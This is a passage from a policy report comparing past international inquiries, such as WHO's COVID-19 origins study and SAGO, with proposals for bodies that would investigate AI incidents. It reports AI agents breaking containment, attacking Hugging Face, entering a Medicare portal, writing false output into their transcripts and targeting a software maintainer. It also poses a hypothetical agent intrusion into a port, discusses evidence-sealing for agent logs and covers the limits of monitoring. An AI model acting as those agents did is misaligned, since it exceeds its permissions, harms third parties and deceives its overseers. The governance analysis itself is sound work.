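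The separation still helped with access. After 2018, Syria continued to receive the fact-finding mission in Damascus but refused to deal with the IIT.

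## The WHO-convened study of the origins of COVID-19

International experts went to Wuhan in January 2021 to study how COVID-19 began, more than a year after doctors in the city had noticed the first cases. By comparison, chemical weapons inspectors entered Douma two weeks after the attack there. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had convened the Wuhan study, but China had to agree to its terms and to the members of the team, half of whom were Chinese scientists.

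### A mandate to find an animal source

In April 2020, Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the pandemic, and China objected. A month later, WHO's member states agreed on a milder resolution, the World Health Assembly's *COVID-19 response* (2020). It asked WHO's Director-General for an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the international health response. A separate paragraph, which does not contain the words "impartial" or "independent", asked him to work with countries and two other agencies to "identify the zoonotic source of the virus", meaning the animal it came from, and how it had reached people.

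The mandate's wording also assumed that the virus came from an animal. This did not strictly exclude a laboratory accident, since a bat virus could have infected a researcher, but the mandate did not call for investigating one.

The World Health Assembly draft resolution lists China among the governments that proposed it. Australia's foreign and health ministers, Payne and Hunt (2020), said in *World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19* that it had more than 130 co-sponsors, and welcomed its "clear mandate" to identify the source of the virus. China and Australia could both support the text partly because it did not specify who would investigate, where, or with what access.

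WHO settled those points with China. According to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), WHO sent experts to China in July 2020, and at their request China arranged a video conference with Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses.

The terms of reference from WHO (2020), dated 31 July, divide the work into two phases. Phase 1 would consist of short studies in Wuhan. Researchers would search hospital records, death registers and stored blood for earlier cases, interview the first known patients, and trace the animals and food on sale at the Huanan market, where many of those patients had worked or shopped. Phase 2 would be longer and could take place in China or elsewhere, depending on the Phase 1 results.

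The study's terms of reference promised an approach "not excluding any hypothesis" but listed no study of any laboratory's records, samples or safety practices. They mentioned laboratory workers once, alongside farm workers, as a group whose stored blood might be worth testing. They were more specific about the possibility that the virus had started outside Wuhan and circulated unnoticed.

They also allowed some of the Phase 1 work to be finished before the foreign experts became involved, and told those experts to add to it rather than duplicate it. They did not say whether the experts could see original records.

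### The joint team

WHO advertised for experts in August 2020 and chose ten, from Australia, Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Sudan, Britain, Vietnam and the United States. It sent the list to China on 30 September. According to the joint report from WHO (2021), China replied two weeks later that it had "no objection". The terms required both sides to agree on the team, so China could have objected. Outsiders cannot tell whether WHO avoided candidates it expected China to refuse.

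The full team had 34 members: 17 from China, the ten foreign experts, and seven staff from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). Peter Ben Embarek of WHO co-led it with Liang Wannian, who had headed the expert panel advising China's health ministry on its response to the outbreak. Every member served in a personal capacity and had an equal say.

Critics objected most to one of the foreign experts, Peter Daszak. He ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had passed American government grants to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In February 2020 he had organised a letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that condemned suggestions of an unnatural origin as conspiracy theories. If the virus had escaped from the institute, his collaborators, and perhaps a project he had helped to fund, would have been responsible.

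WHO says in the joint report that it assessed all the interests members declared, found that none interfered with the work, and shared them with the team. The section on declarations does not say what the interests were. Daszak probably knew more about the institute's research than any other foreign member. The team could have used that knowledge without giving him a vote, as air accident investigators do with aircraft manufacturers.

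The complaint about Daszak also drew attention away from a larger conflict of interest. The Chinese co-leader was helping to judge events that his own government had managed, and any finding of a laboratory accident or a badly regulated market would have embarrassed it.

### Four weeks in Wuhan

The joint study lasted 28 days, from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The foreign members spent the first 14 days in quarantine and could talk to their Chinese colleagues only by video. For the rest of the stay they were under health monitoring, so the team had to plan and agree on every visit and interview in advance.

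Between 29 January and 4 February, members of the team visited two hospitals, two markets, a community centre, the local disease control centres for people and animals, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and an exhibition about COVID-19. They saw the layout of the Huanan market, but the authorities had closed and disinfected it a year earlier. They also met early patients, doctors and laboratory staff.

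The foreign members received almost everything else as results that Chinese researchers had already produced. The joint report says that it describes methods and findings "as presented by" those researchers. For example, staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan had searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019. They identified 92 patients whose symptoms were compatible with COVID-19 and, after further tests and another clinical review, concluded that none had had it. The joint team considered it unlikely that the virus had spread substantially in those months. But the whole team agreed that the search should be repeated, because it had used an early definition of the disease, and a strict definition could easily miss mild cases.

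The most important data covered 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. The team learned that about a third of those with a recorded history had a link to the Huanan market, while nearly 45% had no link to any market. Dominic Dwyer, the team's Australian member, said after returning home that the team had asked for each patient's anonymised records but had mostly received a summary. With individual records, the team could have checked what interviewers asked each patient and how they classified the answers.

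Liang replied that foreign and Chinese members had looked at the same database together in Wuhan, but that Chinese law prohibited copying or photographing some of the data. Both accounts may be accurate. A visitor who reads a database on someone else's screen can ask good questions about it, but can't analyse it independently or recheck it after noticing a problem.

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) describes a man with a link to the Huanan market who developed a cough and fever on 1 December 2019. He went into hospital on 26 December with neurological symptoms and changes in his lungs. A review panel decided that he had inhaled food or liquid because of the neurological problem, so it did not count him as a COVID-19 patient. The assessment suggests that the panel may have ignored his earlier cough and fever. If he did have COVID-19, one of the first known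 cases was linked to the market. Deciding whether he had it is a medical judgement that an outsider cannot make without his notes.

### How the team ranked the explanations

The team considered four ways in which the virus might have reached people. For each, it listed arguments for and against, then chose a label from an opinion scale it called "arbitrary", running from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". It did not attach probabilities to the labels or explain how it had weighed the arguments. The labels are therefore best read as a record of the opinions its members could agree on.

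An expert group set up later, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), assessed much the same explanations in 2025.

| Explanation | Joint team, 2021 | SAGO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From the original host animal to people through another species | Likely to very likely | An animal origin, by either route, is the best supported, but no source animal is known |
| Directly from the original host animal to people | Possible to likely | As above |
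| Through frozen food or its packaging | Possible | No further evidence since 2022 |
| A laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | Impossible to assess without more information |
| Deliberate manipulation followed by a laboratory accident | Not considered | No scientific evidence that favours it over natural evolution |

The team had some reasons to take the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus's closest known relative, and the two shared 96.2% of their genetic sequence. Wuhan's disease control centre had moved its laboratory to a site near the Huanan market on 2 December 2019.

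Against this, the team wrote that no laboratory had any record of a closer relative before the outbreak, that the relevant laboratories in Wuhan were well managed, and that their staff had reported no illness resembling COVID-19 and had tested negative for antibodies. The genetic argument is fairly good, because a virus that differs by almost 4% is separated from SARS-CoV-2 by decades of evolution and could not simply have leaked and started the pandemic. But the claims about records, safety and staff health came largely from the laboratories under suspicion, and the team spent one day at the institute, with no mandate to audit anything there. Its evidence supported a finding that it had been shown no sign of an accident much better than it supported the conclusion that an accident was "extremely unlikely".

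The rating for frozen food makes the ranking look less even-handed. The team acknowledged that this route would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not yet circulating widely, but still rated it "possible", well above a laboratory accident. Chinese officials had promoted the frozen food explanation, under which the virus could have come from abroad. The team proposed further studies of frozen food and of both animal routes. For laboratories, it suggested only regular internal reviews of high-security facilities worldwide and follow-up of any new evidence.

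In a Danish television documentary in August 2021, Ben Embarek said that his Chinese counterparts had at first not wanted the report to mention a laboratory, and had eventually agreed on condition that it did not recommend any specific studies of the laboratory hypothesis. He also said that a researcher infected while collecting samples from bats would fall under one of the likely explanations, although the report had classed accidental infection through laboratory work as extremely unlikely.

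A joint team's agreement is hard to interpret because each conclusion may be what all 34 members believed or what one side conceded in exchange for something else, and the published text looks the same in both cases. In 1905, Admiral Dubasov's dissent at least showed readers where the commissioners disagreed. The WHO report records no votes or dissents, and the party under examination was a co-author, as with the 1986 international report on Chernobyl.

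Readers can still learn from the study by asking whose interest each conclusion served. The Chinese members agreed that the virus had most likely passed through another animal, and that investigators should follow the supply chains from the market to wildlife farms in China. Their government did not welcome these conclusions, so the members' agreement makes them more credible. Their agreement that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely is much weaker evidence, because they would probably have had to say so whatever they thought.

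### Reactions to the report

WHO published the report on 30 March 2021. On the same day, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declined to endorse the study's best-known conclusion. He told member states that the study had not assessed the possibility of a laboratory accident extensively enough, and that he was ready to send specialists to investigate further. He added that team members had told him they had difficulty getting raw data. In WHO's press release, he said that "all hypotheses remain on the table."

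Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, issued a joint statement that day saying that the study had been significantly delayed and had lacked access to complete, original data and samples. They did not propose a different origin. Five of the fourteen countries had a scientist among the ten foreign experts, but these scientists served in a personal capacity, so their agreement to the report did not commit their governments.

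China defended the study as a success. *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), from China's National Health Commission, records a briefing by China's expert members at which officials spoke of "key consensuses" on methods, findings and next steps. Liang also briefed diplomats from 29 European countries and the EU. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that China "took the lead" in the study and had set up the joint team with WHO's experts, but WHO says in the report that it selected the international members to work with a Chinese team. China could therefore present the study as its own act of cooperation and the conclusions as those of an international body.

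In July 2021, WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy minister at the National Health Commission, rejected the plan and said it showed arrogance towards science. The Chinese government maintained that the joint study had already dealt with the laboratory question. It was using a label that the team had taken from an arbitrary scale to argue against collecting the evidence the team had lacked.

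### SAGO

WHO then stopped trying to negotiate another mission and set up a standing group of advisers, SAGO. Tedros announced it in July 2021 and established it that November. This time, WHO chose the members itself after a public call. In October it named 26 candidates, including Yang Yungui of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at least three other members of the joint study, according to *WHO panel on origins of new pathogens includes Wuhan probe members* (2021). The South China Morning Post reported that, after a public consultation, WHO reopened applications for three days to attract more specialists in laboratory safety, ethics and the social sciences. The final group had 27 members.

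SAGO also had a broader mandate, covering all reasonable hypotheses. The framework it wrote for investigating the origin of any new pathogen, which WHO published in 2024, includes laboratory safety as one of six standard lines of inquiry. An investigation that follows the framework will routinely examine nearby laboratories, so a government will find it harder to treat this scrutiny as an accusation.

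But SAGO had less access than the joint team. It could only advise WHO and ask for information. In three and a half years it met 52 times, read the published research, and heard from scientists in several countries, including officials from China's disease control centre. SAGO said in its report of 27 June 2025 that it had no original raw data from any source.

According to WHO (2025), China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. SAGO and WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the origin. Intelligence agencies in both countries had leaned towards a laboratory accident without publishing the evidence. SAGO therefore could not test the main official claims on either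 side.

Some new evidence had appeared since 2021. Chinese scientists followed one of the joint team's recommendations and examined 43,850 samples collected from Wuhan blood donors before 2020. They found no antibodies to the virus, which is modest evidence that it was not yet widespread. Genetic material from the Huanan market also showed that several species of wild animal had been there. Foreign scientists had found part of this data in early 2023, when Chinese researchers briefly posted it in a public database, three years after collecting the samples. The joint team had found no verified reports of live mammals on sale at the market around 2019, even though the study's terms of reference named foxes, wild boar and other live animals sold by ten stallholders in December 2019.

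SAGO concluded that most of the available published evidence supported an animal origin, but that it could not say when, where or how the virus first infected people. Early cases clustered around the Huanan market, even after researchers left out patients with a known link to it. The outbreak may have begun there, or doctors may have been more likely to find cases nearby. SAGO wrote that it could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident until it received more information.

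The evidence about the laboratories had hardly changed since 2021, when the joint team called an accident "extremely unlikely". SAGO's conclusion is less satisfying but more useful, because SAGO identifies which records would settle the matter and who has them. It also doesn't treat the two explanations as equally likely.

SAGO's conclusion was not unanimous. Its 2022 preliminary report recommended further study of the laboratories and recorded that Yang, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Carlos Morel of Brazil disagreed because they saw no new evidence against the joint study's finding. In 2025, Yang, Dedkov and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and Morel resigned two weeks before publication. The 2025 report notes this in a footnote but does not give their reasons, so readers learn less about the disagreement than they did in 2022. WHO thanked all 27 members in its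 release, although only 23 put their names to the report.

The report was poorly received. Inter Press Service (2025) wrote that it offered "little new clarity", and quoted a critic who thought it added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found. These are fair descriptions of its content, but SAGO and its critics worked from much the same public material. Tedros again said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration, and appealed to China and any other country with information to share it.

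WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026), issued in April, proposed 24 people to serve until 2028. If they have the same powers as the first group, they can repeat its requests but can't require any government to answer.

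## Proposals for bodies to investigate AI incidents

Like WHO's advisers, most of the bodies proposed for AI would have no power to demand evidence. Only two of the main proposals would let investigators compel a developer to hand over evidence after an incident, and both are for the United States alone. The proposed international bodies would mostly set standards, test models or collect reports, and several of the international proposals mention incidents only in passing.

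### A registry of containment failures

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set standards for containment, meaning the barriers that stop a model under test from reaching outside systems.

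BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports a proposal that developers tell the body about every security incident in which containment failed. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to measure the harm first. It would probably cover the Medicare breach, which seems to have fallen below the thresholds in EU and Californian law.

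But neither report mentions investigators or a power to demand records. The registry would hold only developers' own accounts of the failures they had noticed. The scientists want the registry to become public eventually. Some delay is reasonable, since an early entry might describe a security flaw that other attackers could still use.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act does not require the European Commission to reconstruct an incident, and the Commission acts only for the EU.

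Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, objects on different grounds, attributing the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. According to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signatories partly agree and called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". His argument is a fair reason to doubt claims about what the models themselves can do, but a weak reason to oppose an investigative body, because air accident investigators also spend much of their time on engineering failures.

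Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger body, which he calls a "technology stability board". BetaKit reports that the board would regulate how developers test, evaluate and release models. Its role after an incident would still be to receive reports.

### A national investigator with the power to compel

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a US federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they said that everyone they knew of who had examined the Hugging Face incident had needed OpenAI's consent. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. It can summon witnesses and demand documents, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it.

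The AI agency would have similar powers to compel documents and testimony. It would also have the staff to examine the systems involved, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena suggest three limits to protect developers' legitimate interests.

One proposal is that an investigation should open only on a clear trigger and stay within the incident. This would prevent an agency from using one event to search a company's records at will, but it could also keep investigators from examining the incident's causes. In July, OpenAI kept its training methods outside the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation, and a company could argue in court that training is not part of "the incident". A law would have to state that investigators may trace a cause back to training.

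Arnold and Llerena would also let the law protect certain confidential information, the usual answer to worries about trade secrets. This would probably be better than letting the company decide what to cut. Congress could define the protected categories, and a judge could settle disputes about them.

Their third limit is to give one agency priority, so that a company does not face several investigations of the same event. Duplication could happen, since several attorneys general had shown interest in the Hugging Face case. Priority would save time and give witnesses one set of questions. But a second investigation can be a useful check on the first, as it was after the loss of flight MH17. Priority within the United States would also not prevent inquiries in other countries.

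The NTSB reports the probable cause of an accident and makes non-binding recommendations. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a US agency whose conclusions would bind developers. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

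For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without security training to find and exploit a software flaw. If a user without that training did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours, even if the attack caused no damage. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and investigate the cause. It would have extensive black-box access to the model, some white-box access, and the relevant documents. It could also order every relevant developer to make the changes it thought necessary.

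This definition covers near misses without a long list of harms, but a developer that made vague or modest claims would have less to report. Ortega also limits the regime to systems that the public can already use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were running internally, so neither event would have counted. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, which looks necessary after the events of 2026.

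Letting the investigating agency issue binding orders would make it harder for a developer to ignore its findings. But the agency would then both investigate incidents and impose rules, roles that US aviation splits between the NTSB and the regulator. It may have to investigate a failure of its own earlier orders. Engineers may also speak less openly to investigators who can order changes at their company.

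Congress has considered other kinds of law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that, judging by its title, is about stopping an AI system. Common Dreams mentions another bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which critics consider far more focused on limiting regulation.

A US agency would have authority over the companies that hold most of the evidence. Other countries would depend on American officials to share that evidence, unless the law gave affected states a right to take part in the investigation, as Annex 13 does for some states after an air accident.

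### Deciding which incidents need an international response

Any investigator needs a rule for opening a case. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident requires governments to act together. An assessor works through them in order. The result is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if governments should share information or help one another, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

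Suppose an American developer is testing an agent on its own premises. The agent breaks into the computers of a port in Kenya, finds a password there, and uses it to copy customs records in Singapore. The port closes for nine hours, but nobody is hurt. The developer notices three weeks later and stops the agent.

| Criterion | Answer for the port |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes, but at first only the developer can tell |
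| 2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as they may for military uses? | No |
| 3. Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable |
| 4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | Possibly, with the Medicare breach |
| 5. Has a recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | There is harm, but probably not severe harm |
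| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Perhaps, since nobody can recall copied records |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that affects others? | Yes |

The third criterion could decide the case because a loss of control leads to "escalate" whatever the damage, just as governments must always report certain diseases on a WHO list. If assessors think the developer kept control because it could stop the agent once it noticed, the port incident probably becomes an "alert". Gomez and colleagues classified a real case as an "alert" in which an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

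The fourth criterion could change the answer because it lets assessors treat several minor incidents with the same cause as one larger incident, as EU rules already require for computer failures at financial firms. If the port break-in had the same cause as dozens of others, the group might be severe enough to escalate. But assessors would need to know the cause to group them, and the developer usually holds that evidence.

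Kenya's position in the first three weeks is worse. Its officials would have the port's logs, which show an intrusion but may not show that an AI agent was behind it. With only those logs, they might never be able to show that the incident meets the first criterion. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged ricin plot in India partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They argue that this gap between what developers and outsiders can see justifies mandatory reporting, and the port case supports their argument.

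They tested the criteria on ten incidents and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". They accept that other assessors might judge some cases differently. Their reasoning is particularly hard to follow for a case of psychological harm to chatbot users, which they escalated because the total harm was severe, even though they found that it did not reach the severe level in any single category. The criteria are a useful checklist, but two governments with different interests could easily reach different answers.

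"Escalate" also assigns nobody to find out what happened. Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger, but governments would still need a body to investigate once it is met.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* collects ideas that gained support, but not consensus, at a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. Under its proposals, a secure channel between governments could carry the developer's report on the port incident to Kenya and Singapore, and a shared database could help others spot similar cases. Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep records of internal use and show them to regulators in confidence, so an American regulator could check which model had run and how it differed from the public version.

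Companies could also report to a trusted intermediary, which would pass on the information in anonymous or combined form. This would protect trade secrets and help other developers fix the same weakness, but it would not help Kenya find out whose agent had closed its port. The experts expected companies to look for root causes in both the model's behaviour and their own operations, so the developer would still be investigating itself.

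National AI safety institutes have the technical skill to investigate AI incidents, but governments designed them without enforcement powers. Companies voluntarily give the institutes early access to models, and might stop if the institutes could punish them. The Future Society therefore suggests formal links between the institutes and regulators that have enforcement powers.

The experts disagreed about how far countries should adopt the same rules. Most wanted common definitions and reporting standards, partly to stop companies from moving to the most lenient country. Others doubted that states with different tolerances for risk would agree on them. The recommendation was for national systems that can exchange information without being identical. Such systems would be enough to deliver a warning, but a joint investigation would need more, including an agreement on who leads it.

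### Agencies on the nuclear model

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, calls on UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Its 22 signatories are leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, although some reports describe it as the work of 22 countries.

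An incident would not necessarily meet that trigger, which concerns what a model can do. For example, a weak agent could close a port using a stolen password. A very capable model might also cross a threshold without harming anyone. The declaration separately says that governments and regional organisations should report serious incidents to one another, but it gives nobody a mandate to investigate them.

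Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would also prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN. But he wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported in Romanian.

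The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. An institution without the United States and China could set standards and collect reports from other countries, but it would have no authority in the two countries where most of the transcripts and engineers are.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer attacks. Fines or prison terms might make executives more careful, and prosecutors could compel evidence in a criminal case. But prosecutors investigate whether someone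 committed an offence, and computer crime laws often require intent. If a company did not intend its agent to attack anyone, prosecutors might close the case without explaining the agent's behaviour.

A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, thought the declaration too modest and wanted it to add mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. The article cites the OECD's anti-bribery system, in which members approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", so no single member, including the country being assessed, can block the result. If powerful states agreed to join, a similar rule could prevent the kind of veto that ended the investigations of chemical attacks in Syria.

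A group of companies and governments has since made another promise to report incidents. On 9 November, in Paris, they pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland's AI Safety Push*.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains in more detail how such an agency might work. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. These three tasks do not include investigating incidents. The agency would grow gradually from the existing network of safety institutes. Monitoring would begin with published documents and remote checks, and inspectors would later visit data centres.

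Belfield considers three criticisms of the comparison with nuclear energy. One is that governments do not agree on the danger from AI, and he answers that testing models will produce the evidence they need. Another is that software is harder to inspect than uranium. He replies that frontier training requires enormous data centres full of scarce chips, which inspectors can find. This is a good answer for monitoring training, but it is less helpful after an incident, when the evidence is mostly text that a developer can copy or delete.

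The third criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments credit it with successfully agreeing standards and detecting violations. But even a successful inspectorate may be of little use after an accident. The IAEA had been setting safeguards for nuclear plants since the late 1950s, yet in 1986 its experts relied on Soviet scientists to explain the Chernobyl accident. A similar agency for AI would need an explicit mandate to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff.

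To deal with governments that refuse to take part, Belfield proposes a separate agreement that would bar countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced AI chips. This would put pressure on most of the world but much less on the United States, whose export controls would be the basis of the scheme. He also acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information, and wants pilot projects to find methods that avoid this. Governments would need assurance against leaks before letting foreign inspectors examine a model that could help others attack them.

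The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in May that OpenAI supported a body led by the United States with China as a member. Both states are missing from the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy. The report mentions no power to investigate. If the body later acquired one, China would have reason to distrust its findings, because the United States is home to most of the companies the body might have to examine.

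### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The presidents' summit in Washington ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced the channel and a continuing dialogue. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

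Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue the talks at a Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Before the summit, the US side expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and keeping people in control of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The two governments also had not published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash.

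The channel might still be useful in the first hours of a crisis. If the port in the earlier example were Chinese, officials in Beijing might see an intrusion from American computers and suspect the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has noted that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A quick call would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. To be convincing, the United States would have to show China evidence, such as the agent's instructions and transcript, and neither government has said it would share such evidence.

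Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both governments could agree to the channel probably because it requires much less of them than a treaty would. Neither has to admit the other's investigators or accept anyone's findings.

### Which proposals include an investigation

Only the two American proposals specify an investigative mandate. The table shows what each proposal would do about an incident. "Open" means that the proposal's supporters have not publicly settled the point or that accounts of the proposal don't mention it.

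| Proposal | What opens a case | Who takes part | What it could compel | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena's US agency | A clear trigger, still to be defined | Federal investigators and outside experts | Documents and testimony | Causes and recommendations, if it follows the NTSB |
| Ortega's US regime | An event that weakens a safety claim | A government agency | Access to models and documents | Causes and binding changes |
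| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Eight questions | Open | Nothing | Escalate, alert or discard |
| The Future Society's infrastructure | Incidents and near misses | Regulators, intermediaries and companies | Reports and records of internal use | Shared lessons |
| The scientists' registry | A containment failure | Open | Open | A record, eventually public |
| The Finnish and Norwegian institution | A capability threshold | UN member states | Open | Open |
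| Belfield's agency | Routine monitoring | Inspectors | Inspections that states have accepted | Whether states and companies comply |
| OpenAI's US-led body | Open | Governments, including China | Open | Benchmarks and shared information |
| The US–China channel | A "serious incident", undefined | Open | Nothing | A warning |

None of the proposals would clearly have an international body attribute an incident to a company or a state. The two American agencies would come closest to attributing incidents, since finding the cause would often show which company had made the mistake.

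### Securing the evidence beforehand

An investigator who arrives after an incident can examine only what the developer has kept. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for what they require when an AI system has to be stopped. Seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop one, and none fully specifies what the operator must then preserve. Stopping an agent in a hurry can destroy evidence, for instance if the operator wipes the machines it ran on. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence on which a decision to stop depends.

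The simplest remedy is to require operators to keep logs. The Future Society's experts wanted the law to specify how long operators of important AI systems must retain records, and when regulators or affected people may see them. Keeping logs costs little compared with running a frontier model, but a requirement to keep them can't show that they are accurate.

Sokolov (2026) tries to solve this second problem in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. He compares an ordinary log to one an aircraft's crew writes for itself, and proposes adding something closer to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and independent investigators open.

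Sokolov's design begins with a software record of each action an AI agent takes, including who authorised it, which tools the agent used and what resulted. The software signs and links the entries, so changing one later leaves a detectable break. But Sokolov notes that the operator controls this software. If the operator secretly ran a different model or switched off a safety filter, the software could still produce a correctly signed record.

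The second part is a security chip that the operator can't rewrite. As the computer starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each component that loads, which is a short code that changes if the component changes at all. The operator can set this up to include the model. When the agent acts, the chip signs a statement that combines these fingerprints with a fingerprint of the result and a fresh random number from an outside checker. The checker compares the statement with the values that the approved model and software should produce. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement.

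Sokolov tested this with four cases. The checker accepted a genuine record, detected a change that stood in for a different model, identified a resubmitted old statement, and rejected a forged result. This shows that the steps fit together, but he used an artificial record, a stand-in for the model, and software that imitates a security chip, so the test does not show that the method works on real machines.

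The method would also omit some of the evidence an inquiry needs. A sealed record would preserve false output that an agent had already put into its transcript, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. A better recorder would also collect and seal commands and network traffic from outside the agent's reach.

Sokolov acknowledges that his method requires readers to trust the chip's manufacturer and the checker instead of the developer. That may be an easy choice in a domestic case, but in a dispute between the US and Chinese governments, each might suspect the other of having influenced the manufacturer.

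A government that runs the AI system is harder still to check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system. Sealed records would therefore help most with a company that wants outsiders to believe it, and least if one government accused another of attacking it with an agent.

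## What the cases show about mandate, membership and access

The table sets the inquiries side by side, in the order in which they first reported.

| Inquiry | Who opened it | Could it attribute or recommend? | Who sat | What it saw | Who accepted the findings | Later revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1905 | Britain and Russia | Attribute, including blame | One officer each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria | Witnesses from both sides, and what each government chose to supply | Both governments let it stand; the Russian member dissented | No |
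| *Red Crusader*, 1962 | Britain and Denmark | Neither, though it judged conduct | Three members from other countries | Hearings and radar records | Both governments, as they had promised | No |
| Flight 007, 1983 and 1993 | ICAO's Council | Neither, though it drew conclusions | ICAO's investigators | No recorders or Soviet tapes until 1993 | Not the Soviet Union in 1983; four governments accepted the facts in 1993 | Yes, in 1993 |
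| Chernobyl, 1986 and 1992 | The IAEA | No clear limit; it blamed the operators | Soviet and foreign experts, then INSAG | Soviet presentations, then fuller Soviet reports | The Soviet team helped write the first report | Yes, in 1992 |
| OPCW fact-finding in Syria, from 2014 | The OPCW's Director-General, with Syria's consent | Neither | OPCW inspectors | Witnesses and samples; late access to Douma | Syria and Russia disputed the Douma finding | No |
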